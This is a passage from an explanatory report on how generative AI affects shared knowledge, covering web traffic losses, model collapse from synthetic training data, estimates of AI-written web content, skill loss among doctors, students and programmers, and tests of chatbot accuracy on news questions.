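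Sites could also charge bots for each page they fetch, but a bot can fetch a page once and use it to answer thousands of people. The bicycle site lost 4,000 visits worth $80. If the answer engine's bot fetched 100 pages a month, the AI company would have to pay 80 cents a page to make up the loss, or 40 times what a human visit brings in. At the price of a human visit, the site would get only $2. A charge for each answer that uses the page would match the loss more closely, but the site would have to trust the AI company's count.

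Payment does much less for volunteers. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* notes that Stack Overflow signed a deal with OpenAI in 2024 and that some contributors protested against the use of their posts. The number of questions fell by another 73 per cent the following year. The deal probably didn't cause that fall, but it gave people no new reason to post, because they had written for recognition or to help someone and the fee went to the company. Stack Overflow also has little to sell, because its posts carry licences that let others reuse them if they give credit and share adaptations on the same terms. Wikipedia could use payments from AI companies to cover the cost of serving their bots, but it would still need readers who become editors.

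Britain's competition authority has proposed letting publishers keep their work out of Google's AI Overviews. A publisher that opts out alone may gain little, because Google can summarise someone else's page and the reader still won't click. If most publishers opted out together, the summaries would get worse and Google would have a reason to offer better terms. But each publisher would then be tempted to return and be the one that Google cites.

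Copyright law may help some publishers, since courts can consider whether a new use takes the place of the original. The experiment is evidence that AI Overviews replace visits, but not that they copy protected text. Copyright protects an author's wording, not the facts reported. A publisher that won would probably receive damages or a licence fee, which would have the same limits as any other payment.

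Changing the search page would bring back visits as well as income. In the experiment, AI Overviews reduced clicks only when they appeared at the top of the page, as more than 80 per cent of them did. Google could move them down or make source links more prominent, and competition authorities might require it to if they found that it was unfairly favouring its own product. The researchers did not vary the position at random, so the change should be tested first. It would not help sites whose users now go straight to a chatbot instead of searching.

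Visits from search could recover quickly, since people in the experiment clicked more within two weeks of losing the summaries. Stack Overflow would take longer to revive because experts have little reason to return until people ask questions there, which people have little reason to do until they expect an expert to answer.

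## Models trained on text written by models

Developers collect much of their training text from the web. People now post fewer answers on forums such as Stack Overflow, while LLMs write a growing share of new web pages. Later models therefore learn increasingly from the output of earlier ones, including its mistakes and invented references. Researchers worry that this could cause model collapse, in which models' output becomes less varied and less accurate over several generations.

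### How rare cases disappear

Suppose one recipe in a collection of 10,000 uses an unusual herb. A model learns how common each recipe is and writes a new collection of 10,000. On average, one of these will use the herb, but there is a 37 per cent chance that none will. If none does, a second model trained only on the new collection could not bring the herb back. More common recipes would survive the first round, but their numbers would also drift at random, and some would eventually reach zero.

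In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) show that if each model exactly copies the proportions in its sample of the previous model's output, items keep disappearing until only one is left. Each item's chance of being the one left equals its share of the original data. They call the loss of rare cases early collapse. In late collapse, the output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data.

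Real models also make errors because they may be too simple for the data or learn imperfectly. How they generate text can speed up the loss. *ForTIFAI* (2025) points out that common methods favour likely wording, so even a perfect model would produce too much typical text.

### The loss in numbers

The same thing happens to measurements such as height. Suppose a model assumes that heights follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), estimates its mean and variance from *n* people, and then generates *n* new heights for the next model. The usual maximum-likelihood estimate measures the spread around the sample's own mean. Because that mean is always at least as close to the sample as the true one, the estimate is slightly too small on average:

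expected new variance = (1 − 1/*n*) × old variance.

With *n* = 100, each generation loses 1 per cent of the variance on average, so about 37 per cent (0.99^100) remains after 100 generations. The effect on extreme cases is much larger. If the variance fell to that level and the mean stayed the same, the share of heights more than three original standard deviations from the mean would fall from about 1 in 370 to about 1 in 1.4 million.

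Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* removes the bias, so the expected variance stays constant. But Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still shrinks to zero in the long run. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor, and a fall of 10 per cent followed by a rise of 10 per cent leaves 99 per cent of the original. The variance therefore shrinks in most runs, but grows enough in a few to keep the average constant. With 100 samples per generation, the median run keeps about 36 per cent of its variance after 100 generations with the correction, and about 13 per cent without it.

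Larger samples slow the loss. With a million samples, the expected variance would take about a million generations to fall to 37 per cent of its original value. Developers train on trillions of tokens (words or parts of words), so sampling alone would hardly affect the common features of language. It is more likely to erase facts that few people write about. A fact that appears on average only once in each new dataset has about a 37 per cent chance of vanishing in the next round, however large the dataset is.

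### The first well-known experiments

Shumailov and colleagues made model collapse widely known with a paper in *Nature*. They took OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and trained it further on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then gave it each passage of 64 tokens and had it write the next 64, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the process for several generations.

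The researchers measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has for the next token, so a lower score is better. The first model scored 34 on real text. When later models were trained without any of the original articles, their scores worsened by 20 to 28 points. When they kept a random 10 per cent of the original data in each generation, scores worsened only slightly.

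In one example, the researchers gave the models a passage about medieval church towers. By the ninth generation, the output was a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. To rule out repetition as the cause of the collapse, the researchers also penalised the models for repeating phrases, and later models performed even worse. Later models also produced text that the first model would never have written, so they were adding new errors as well as losing rare but genuine material.

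The experiment used a small model and a text-generation method that favours likely wording. In its harsher version, each model was also trained only on the output of the model just before it, a setup that no developer has any reason to copy.

### Adding to real data instead of replacing it

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues tested what happens when developers keep the original data. They trained small language models on children's stories and had each model write as many new stories as the original dataset contained. They then trained the next model either on the new stories alone or on the old and new stories together. Replacing the old stories increased the error with each generation, but adding to them kept it level or reduced it.

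They explain the difference with linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. Each generation produces *T* data points with *d* input variables and random noise of variance σ². The first model's expected error, measured as the squared distance from the true relationship, is

*c* = σ²*d* / (*T* − *d* − 1).

If each new dataset replaces the last, the error after *n* generations is *cn*. If the data accumulate, it is

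*c*(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²),

which never exceeds *c*π²/6, or about 1.64*c*. The *n*th batch makes up only 1/*n* of the accumulated data, so its noise has only 1/*n* of the effect, and squaring this gives 1/*n*². After 100 generations, the error is 100 times the first model's with replacement and 1.63 times with accumulation.

Accumulation also gives later models more data, which might have explained the result. To test this, the researchers replaced the old stories with increasingly large sets of synthetic ones. The models still got worse, though more slowly, so keeping the original data matters too.

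Accumulation worked less well for images. When the researchers trained models to generate faces, the error still rose slowly, and the faces lost details such as glasses. We can also learn little about human writing from the stories, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" ones.

The two teams disagree partly because they define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean error that grows without limit, while Shumailov and colleagues include the loss of rare cases, which could happen even if average error stayed low. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites evidence that accumulation can produce a worse model than training on real data alone. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic data can stop a model from improving further. These results are compatible with those of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, since a model can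 stop improving without getting steadily worse.

*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) reports an argument that languages with little written material could suffer these losses earlier and more severely than others, because they are already rare in the training data.

Later work has looked for the minimum amount of real data needed to prevent collapse. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) finds that repeatedly fitting a Gaussian need not lead to collapse, even as the share of real data falls towards zero. This is encouraging, but a Gaussian has no equivalent of a little-known fact that appears on three web pages, so the result does not establish that language models would retain such facts.

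### How much of the web is machine-written

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that in August 2026 about 24 per cent of web pages contained text that AI had written or edited. They used 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that developers often use to train models. The share was 32.8 per cent for pages only in English and 17.0 per cent for pages with no English. The overall share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the previous two years.

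Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* found signs of AI authorship on only 10 per cent of English pages in July 2026, although it used the same archive and a version of the same detector, Open Pangram. Visokay and colleagues corrected their results for AI text the detector misses, but that correction explains little of the gap. If the detector caught 72 per cent of AI text, as it did on one English benchmark, and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of human text, Pew's 10 per cent would imply a true share of about 13 per cent.

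The teams also seem to have set the detector differently, since it wrongly flagged about 1 per cent of English pages from before ChatGPT in Pew's study and 4.5 per cent in Visokay and colleagues'. The two teams chose pages differently too, and Visokay and colleagues left out those with fewer than 500 characters of text. Until someone runs both methods on the same pages, the share for English could plausibly be anywhere between the two estimates.

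Estimates for new text are higher because old pages can't contain much AI writing. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) puts the share at about 35 per cent of new English-language websites by mid-2025. Pew found a similar share among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, but only 10 to 15 per cent of pages in its samples had a date. The marketing firm Graphite, in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, estimates that half of new articles are written mainly by AI, a share that has barely changed since early 2025. All these figures are well below a 2022 forecast by Europol, the European Union's police agency, that AI would generate 90 per cent of online content by 2026 (Axios, *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet*, 2025).

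Detectors are much worse in other languages. Open Pangram caught only 36.3 per cent of AI text on a multilingual benchmark. Visokay and colleagues added a second detector, Binoculars, for pages with English text, but estimated that it did little better than chance on real web pages. Their result therefore depends heavily on one detector and on how well benchmarks represent the web. High agreement between detectors can also be misleading. Pew Research Center found that Open Pangram and a commercial version agreed on 96 per cent of pages, but most pages were human-written, so the two would have agreed on many by chance. They scored 0.61 on a scale that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement.

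Dolezal and colleagues found that web texts became more similar in meaning and more positive in tone as AI text spread, but they found no significant evidence that factual accuracy or variety of style fell.

### Filtering and checking synthetic text

Developers can try to remove AI text before training. Let *r* be the share of human-written text, *f* the share of it that the filter wrongly throws away, and *m* the share of AI text that the filter misses. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) gives the share of human text after filtering as

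*r*(1 − *f*) / (*r*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *r*)*m*).

Based on Visokay and colleagues' figures for English-only pages and the detector's benchmark score of 72 per cent, filtering would reduce the share of AI text from 32.8 to about 12.5 per cent. For pages with no English, the share would fall only from 17 to about 12 per cent, even if the filter never discarded human writing by mistake.

Filtering could also remove some of the variety it is meant to protect. In Visokay and colleagues' study, Open Pangram flagged as machine-written 28.5 per cent of the pages from before 2022 that contained English and another language, though people almost certainly wrote nearly all of them.

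Another approach is to keep only the synthetic text that passes a check. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which checked synthetic data worked much better than unchecked data, and sometimes better than a full human-written dataset. This suits mathematics and programming, where a computer can test a proof or run the code. A claim about a village's history is much harder to check if only two people have ever written about the village.

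The checker's mistakes also affect what the model learns. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) argues that checking moves collapse instead of eliminating it, because over many rounds the model comes to imitate the checker. For example, if a checker rejected correct but unusual answers, later models would see fewer and fewer of these answers.

### Why models have kept improving

So far, models have improved despite the spread of AI text. In the test by Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, for example, models released in 2026 invented references less often than the average for all 26 models tested. Developers' practice is also closer to accumulating data than to replacing it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues note that Meta trained the first three versions of Llama on 1.4 trillion, 2 trillion and 15 trillion tokens, presumably a growing mixture of human and machine text.

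Developers can also choose which sites to take training text from. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 11.6 per cent of pages from the web's most central sites, the ones that other important sites link to most, compared with 27.5 per cent for the least central. Unlike in the laboratory experiments, people often select or edit AI text before publishing it, which may remove some mistakes.

But steady improvement doesn't show that synthetic text is harmless, because larger models and better training could be hiding a loss. Outsiders can't easily tell without seeing the training data. A model could also improve at mathematics while getting worse at rare dialects. A more direct test would be to ask successive models about facts that appear on only a few pages and check whether their answers get worse.

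If such a test showed damage, developers could train again on older text, such as Common Crawl's archive, which goes back to 2008. Retraining would be expensive, and the older text would not cover later events, so developers would still need people to write about them. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that AI companies share information about which text their models produced, which would make newer human writing easier to find.

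### Knowledge can narrow even if models do not

Public knowledge could narrow even if models never got worse. Peterson simulated this "knowledge collapse", which *Doom Researching* (2026) describes as a narrowing of the ideas that people actively use. In the simulation, people can learn from the full range of sources or pay less for AI answers that stay close to the most common views. If enough people choose the AI answers, rare ideas drop out of public knowledge, even though the original sources still exist.

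Uncommon knowledge can become harder to find even if a chatbot's answers never get worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 100 sources on a crop disease mentions an old remedy, and that 1,000 farmers each read five sources at random. About 49 of them will learn of the remedy. If 900 of the farmers instead ask a chatbot that gives only the most common advice, about 5 of the 1,000 will learn of it. Farmers who know only the most common treatment may then write the next guides, making the remedy harder to find even for people who still read widely.

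Each farmer may be choosing sensibly, since most would never have needed the remedy. But a farmer who found it could have told the others, and farmers don't consider this benefit to others when they decide to save time.

Removing AI text from the web would not prevent this. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for a list of the best films, then writes an article about them without its help. A detector would correctly classify the text as human-written, even though the model chose the films. The paper notes that writers who all rely on Google's top results can have a similar effect, but AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

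The size of the effect depends on what people would have read otherwise. Someone who used to open only the first search result may get a wider range of views from a chatbot, and can ask it for unusual ones. In science, Bekkerman and colleagues found little sign that whole disciplines had narrowed since 2022.

People may also change how they use AI when it fails them. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes Collins and colleagues' simulation of Rogers' paradox, in which an easy way to copy others' knowledge leaves a population no better off on average, because fewer people find things out for themselves. Adding an AI system to copy from did not remove the paradox, but the population benefited when people could learn for themselves after a copied answer failed.

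*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) reaches a similar judgement about another model of knowledge collapse, in which AI replaces human effort without renewing the shared knowledge that the effort produced. The model's result depends on how much AI's help reduces people's effort, which its creators did not measure. The model also assumes that AI can't create general knowledge itself, which is harder to defend given the new mathematical proofs.

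People can learn from a failure only if they notice it. A farmer whose crop dies after the usual treatment has a reason to look further, but one whose crop grows slightly less well may never suspect that a better remedy exists. As long as an archive keeps the old guide, anyone who thinks to look there can quickly recover the remedy.

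## Skills lost when machines do the work

An old guide found in an archive helps only someone who can judge whether its advice is sound. People develop that judgement mostly through practice, and they can lose that practice through cognitive offloading, which means handing mental work to a tool. People have done this since they began writing things down, and much of it is harmless. But knowledge production suffers if too few people can still check the machines' output.

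### Losing a skill, never learning it, and no longer needing it

A radiologist who relies on software for years may become worse at reading scans without it, and a trainee who starts with the software may never learn how. An accountant who has forgotten long division has probably lost nothing of value. All three would do badly on a test without their tools, so a low score doesn't show whether someone has lost a valuable skill, never learned it, or forgotten one they don't need.

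A radiologist whose skills fade from relying on software can probably recover them with practice. A trainee who never learned to read scans unaided needs a teacher, and teachers become scarce if a whole generation learned by relying on software. Accountants can manage without long division because calculators are almost never wrong. But as long as software misses some tumours, someone has to notice them, and people learn to do that by reading scans themselves.

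A shortage of such people could take a long time to appear. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a field has 1,000 experts who can check its work. Training takes 10 years and experts then work for 25, so 40 retire and 40 replace them each year. From today, half of new trainees fail to learn the skill. The number of experts stays at 1,000 for 10 years, while people already in training qualify, and then falls by 20 a year. If people in the field notice after 15 years, when 900 experts are left, and fix the training at once, the number still falls to 700 because the next trainees need 10 years to qualify. Unless the field trains more people than before, the number won't start to rise until year 35.

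### Doctors working without their AI

The best-known evidence that experts lose skills comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, then switched it on or off according to the date. The study compares the doctors' unaided examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced with those in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before the change and in 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

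This was an observational study, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found a fall in detection rates, but they did not adjust for workload. The centres with the highest detection rates at the start also saw the largest falls, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period.

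Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before it was introduced. In a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. If the doctors had lost only unaided skill, the AI should have made up for much of the loss. The low rate therefore suggests that workload or a different mix of patients affected examinations both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues instead propose that the earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because doctors in them had become worse at working without it.

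Even if AI caused the fall in detection, the doctors may not have lost their skill. They had an average of 27.6 years' experience and still did almost half of their examinations without AI, so three months seems a short time to forget. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that they became less motivated and focused when the AI was off. An inattentive doctor can miss as many growths as an unskilled one, but should recover sooner. The average number of advanced adenomas found, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

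*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, describes the study as a reassuring signal for colonoscopy with AI. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised trials, which could separate the effect of AI from changes in patients and workload.

### Trials with learners

Researchers have already run such trials with people learning something new. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave high-school students access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Some used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which was instructed to help students who were stuck without giving them the full solution. According to PsyPost, the trial involved nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes at a large school in Turkey, with four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023.

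During practice, GPT Base raised students' scores by 48 per cent and GPT Tutor by 127 per cent. But when they later worked without AI, students who had used GPT Base scored 17 per cent lower than those who had never had it. GPT Tutor largely prevented this harm. Knowledge at Wharton reports that students who used AI were too optimistic about their learning.

The trial covered one subject at one school and was too short to show whether the harm would last. However, everyday use may resemble GPT Base more than GPT Tutor. FutureEd notes that, according to Anthropic, many college students appear to use AI to get answers.

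*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a trial for Anthropic that asked 52 working programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used. Half could ask a chatbot, which was able to write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The chatbot group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, according to InfoQ. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The chatbot group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes on their questions to it.

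The largest gap was in questions about finding errors in code. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to resolve them, while the typical chatbot user ran into only one. In its account of the trial, Anthropic stresses that people will still need the skills to catch errors and oversee AI in high-stakes work.

Chatbot users who left most of the writing or debugging to the AI averaged 24 to 39 per cent on the quiz, depending on how they used it. Those who asked for explanations, or asked only about concepts, averaged 65 to 86 per cent, about as well as people without AI, or better. But only two to seven people followed each pattern of use, and they chose it themselves, so the difference may be because keener programmers asked better questions.

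Participants also took the quiz right after at most 35 minutes of work, for which they were paid a flat fee and told to be quick. Programmers who needed Trio for their jobs might have tried harder to learn it. But Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when they use newer tools, which need less human involvement than a chatbot.

AI can also teach well. Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, compared a purpose-built AI tutor with physics classes at Harvard. Each of 194 students took one lesson with the tutor and another in class. They learned about twice as much with the tutor, in less time. The researchers designed the tutor to take students through problems one step at a time and gave it worked solutions. They studied only two lessons and tested students straight afterwards, so the result doesn't show what effect a year of such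 teaching would have.

Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), a review of classroom studies, also concludes that general-purpose chatbots can harm students' critical thinking when used without support that makes the students do part of the work. Microsoft sells such tools, so it had little commercial reason to reach that conclusion.

The evidence over longer periods is observational. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest site that does not enforce limits on AI, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, unless they were on the roster of either of two major competitions, the ICPC for university students and the IOI for school students. Among people who joined in the AI era and reached the ICPC, those whose practice shifted more towards AI-like patterns performed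 better without AI. The paper suggests that these competitions select people who use AI to add to their practice instead of replacing it. But people who were already losing interest may have relied on AI more, so AI may not have caused the slower improvement.

Comparing homework scores with exam scores isn't enough for schools to tell whether AI weakens students' skills. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) found that students scored much higher on assignments for which AI was available than in supervised exams without it. Assignments and exams also differ in format, timing and stakes, so AI may explain only part of the gap.

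### What brain recordings can show

Some of the most alarming claims about lost skills rest on much weaker evidence. For the preprint *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna and colleagues recorded electrical activity in the brains of 54 people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or unaided. The ChatGPT users had more trouble quoting from their own essays and showed weaker connectivity, a measure of how closely signals from different parts of the scalp are related. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, write that ChatGPT appeared to work by "changing neural connectivity in users' brains".

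The recordings show brain activity during the task, whereas that wording suggests a lasting change. Asking for an essay and copying it is different work from composing one, so the recordings would probably differ even if nobody's abilities had changed. A fourth session, in which people switched methods, did look for after-effects, but only 18 people took part, and just nine of them moved from ChatGPT to writing unaided. People who had written unaided from the start had already practised it three times, which could explain much of the difference.

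The finding about memory is easier to interpret but unsurprising, since people remember less of a text they did not compose. Researchers would have to compare people's unaided writing months later to find out whether ChatGPT makes them worse writers.

### A model of collapsing knowledge

In a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, Acemoglu and colleagues model what happens to shared knowledge when individuals learn less. Their model is about whether people make the effort to learn, while Peterson's simulation was about which ideas they read.

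In the model, a good decision requires general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. People acquire both through the same effort, but they make that effort only to understand their own case, because each person adds too little to general knowledge to affect their own results. When AI gives them accurate advice about their case, they study less and pass on less general knowledge to the next generation.

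Let *X* be the precision of general knowledge, which is higher when people's estimates are closer to the truth. Let *e* be each person's effort, *N* the number of people who share what they learn, *k* the general knowledge that a unit of effort produces, and *D* how much the world changes between generations. The next generation then inherits

*X*′ = 1 / (*D* + 1/(*X* + *kNe*)).

People's effort to learn adds to general knowledge, while changes in the world make some of it obsolete. If people learn too little to replace what goes out of date, general knowledge declines. Further learning then becomes less rewarding, under the model's assumption that knowledge of a particular case is worthless without general knowledge.

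Whether this can end in a self-reinforcing collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, which is roughly the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1 per cent. When the stock of general knowledge, *X*, is already very small, cutting it to a quarter halves the reward for learning and reduces the effort needed to maintain the stock to a sixteenth. If the elasticity is 4, halving the reward also reduces people's actual effort to a sixteenth. If the elasticity is higher, their effort falls faster than the effort needed, so a small stock shrinks towards nothing. A larger stock can survive if AI advice is only moderately accurate, but it also collapses if accuracy exceeds a critical level.

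Below an elasticity of 4 there is no such trap, though more accurate advice still lowers the stock. At 4, people respond very strongly to rewards, and a 10 per cent fall in the reward would cut their effort by about a third. Acemoglu and colleagues don't estimate the real figure, but they expect effort to be less elastic in fields such as medicine, where compulsory training ensures a minimum of learning.

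The result depends on the assumption that general knowledge is a by-product of what people learn for their own purposes. If people could produce general knowledge separately, as paid researchers often do, AI advice on individual cases would not have to reduce it. Acemoglu and colleagues examine a weaker link, in which 1 per cent less effort reduces a person's contribution to general knowledge by *β* per cent. The trap then requires an elasticity above 4/*β*, or 8 if *β* is a half. If *β* is zero, AI advice no longer affects the stock of general knowledge.

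General knowledge disappears completely only if AI also adds none of its own. In one extension of the model, AI contributes a fixed amount each generation. By the paper's equation, a contribution of only a tenth of the highest possible *X* would keep the stock at about 27 per cent of that maximum, even if people stopped learning altogether. Acemoglu and colleagues consider such contributions most realistic where a computer can check the results, as with formal proofs.

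In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model leaves out overlapping generations, even though older people pass on much of what a community knows. If some older people kept learning and teaching no matter how good AI became, they would also keep the stock of knowledge from falling to zero, but they would eventually need successors who had learned enough to replace them.

In the model, more accurate AI advice makes people better off up to a point, then makes them worse off. The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, describes the resulting policy as a temporary moratorium on agentic AI followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique that has also appeared as *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence*, considers this policy politically infeasible. The policy would also be hard to justify to a patient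 who received worse advice so that later generations would know more. Both papers favour improving how people pool what they learn, which in the model always makes people better off.

### The comparison with calculators

*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* also notes that earlier technologies often raised similar alarms. Calculators are an obvious comparison. Hembree and Dessart (1986) combined the results of 79 studies in *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators in Precollege Mathematics Education*. Students who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally kept their pencil-and-paper skills, and average students could even improve them. The exception was fourth grade (about age nine or ten), when sustained use seemed to hold back average students' basic skills.

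Those results support using AI alongside teaching, especially once students know the basics. But a calculator is so reliable that its users seldom need to check it, and they still have to decide what to calculate. A chatbot can make that decision for them and get it wrong. Knowledge of arithmetic also doesn't go out of date, so *D* would be zero in the model and nobody would have to renew that knowledge, whereas medicine and programming keep changing. In *AI Epistemic Risks*, Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that the cognitive offloading AI allows is different in kind from what earlier technologies allowed.

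The comparison works better for small tasks where mistakes are easy to find and correct. For example, Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz because programmers can fix syntax errors with a quick search. A programmer can sensibly stop memorising commands but still needs to understand what the program does.

### Training that preserves practice

GPT Tutor shows that a fairly simple change can prevent much of the harm to learners. Some companies now offer similar settings, such as ChatGPT's Study Mode, but it is hard to get people to use them when an ordinary chatbot is just as easy to open. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. About 25 per cent still did in a second pilot with stricter warnings.

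Supervised exams without AI would give students a reason to practise, whatever tools they used at home. The exams would have to test skills that people still need, such as finding an error in an analysis. Otherwise, students would spend time on skills they no longer need, such as long division.

Experienced professionals may need more than regular days without AI, since the Polish doctors already had those. Doctors could examine a patient first and then use the AI to check for anything they missed, which would give them practice and feedback. This would take longer, and someone should test whether it works before hospitals adopt it widely.

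Employers have less reason than society to pay for such training, because a junior who learns the work may take the skill to a competitor. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a model by Ide in which automating entry-level tasks can slow long-term growth, because novices no longer learn unwritten knowledge from experts. Professional bodies could require a minimum of unaided work from every trainee, so that no firm would lose out to its rivals by providing it.

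Teachers can change how a class uses AI within a term, but it is less clear how quickly people would regain a lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues could learn something about this by retesting the same doctors after several months without AI.

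## What people believe and whom they trust

Someone who cannot check an answer has to decide whether to believe whoever gave it. Marchal, Chan and colleagues point out in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) that people have always depended on scientists, journalists and others, because nobody has time to master every subject. Chatbots are taking over part of that role. The share of people in six countries who use generative AI for news each week rose from 3 per cent in 2024 to 6 per cent in 2025 and 9 per cent in 2026, according to ECO's *Só 8% das pessoas usam IA para notícias* (2026), which summarises a Reuters Institute survey. Many more people come across AI answers without looking for them. Across nine countries, 57 per cent had seen AI in a search engine in the past week.

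### Wrong answers about the news

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, tested how well AI assistants answer questions about the news. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The questions came from real searches and were not chosen to trip the assistants up. Journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them. They judged accuracy, sourcing, context, whether the answer separated opinion from fact, and whether it added opinions that its source did not contain. For each criterion, they recorded no issues, some issues or significant issues. An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

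The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45 per cent of answers. Twenty per cent of answers had a significant problem with accuracy, and 31 per cent had one with sourcing, such as a link that did not support the claim. Gemini had significant issues in 76 per cent of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing, while the other three assistants had them in 30 to 37 per cent. Without Gemini, the overall figure would have been about 34 per cent.

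Out-of-date information was a common fault. In late May 2025, some answers from ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini named Francis as the current Pope, although he had died in April. Copilot's answer even included the date of his death. Significant issues other than sourcing affected 48 per cent of answers on whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, compared with 9 per cent of answers on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

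The journalists did not score newspapers or broadcasts on the same scale, so the test can't show whether chatbots are worse than the news people would otherwise get. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, and they asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' reports where possible, which few ordinary users would do. But a newspaper can print a correction for the same readers, whereas a chatbot makes its mistakes in private conversations and the user may never find out.

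The assistants had improved since the BBC's first test six months earlier. On BBC questions alone, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51 to 37 per cent. The share with significant accuracy problems fell only from 31 to 25 per cent, which could be due to chance, since the two rounds covered just 362 and 237 answers. Polish researchers later repeated the international test and presented similar results in January 2026 (Markowska, *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, 2026). The EBU was still quoting its 2025 figures in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). Companies have since replaced the models those figures describe, so today's error rate could be much lower.

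Few users would notice the errors. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Checking a single answer could take the journalists in the EBU test several hours. ECO reports that 72 per cent of people who use AI for news trust the answers.

The wider public is more sceptical. The Armenian news site mitk.am (2026) reports a survey of 5,113 people in Britain, Denmark and Germany by two researchers at the University of Strathclyde. Only 29 per cent trusted chatbots as a source of political information, and 61 per cent did not. People who trusted traditional media were more likely to use AI for political information, although the researchers had expected chatbots to attract people who had lost faith in newspapers and television. Many people used chatbots alongside other sources,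 to check what they had read there.

Chatbot errors can also damage trust in the organisations whose work they use. The EBU and BBC found that 15 per cent of the answers that referred to a participating broadcaster's content seriously misrepresented it. One Perplexity answer attributed to Czech Radio the false claim that Czech law prohibits surrogacy. In a separate BBC survey, 42 per cent of British adults said they would trust an original news source less if an AI summary of it contained errors. The broadcaster can then lose trust over a mistake that it did not make and may not know about, which is another externality.

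AI companies could avoid some errors by having their assistants admit more often that they don't know. In the first BBC test, assistants refused to answer 3 per cent of questions, but in the second they refused only 0.5 per cent. Companies could also limit the sources their assistants use. ChatEurope (2026), a chatbot run by European media organisations, answers only from articles in a database that editors compiled, and links to them. Its team says this works when the articles contain the answer, but many users want personal advice that news articles can't give. The chatbot received just under 89,700 messages in 16 months, so it remains a very small alternative to ChatGPT.

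### The same answers for everyone

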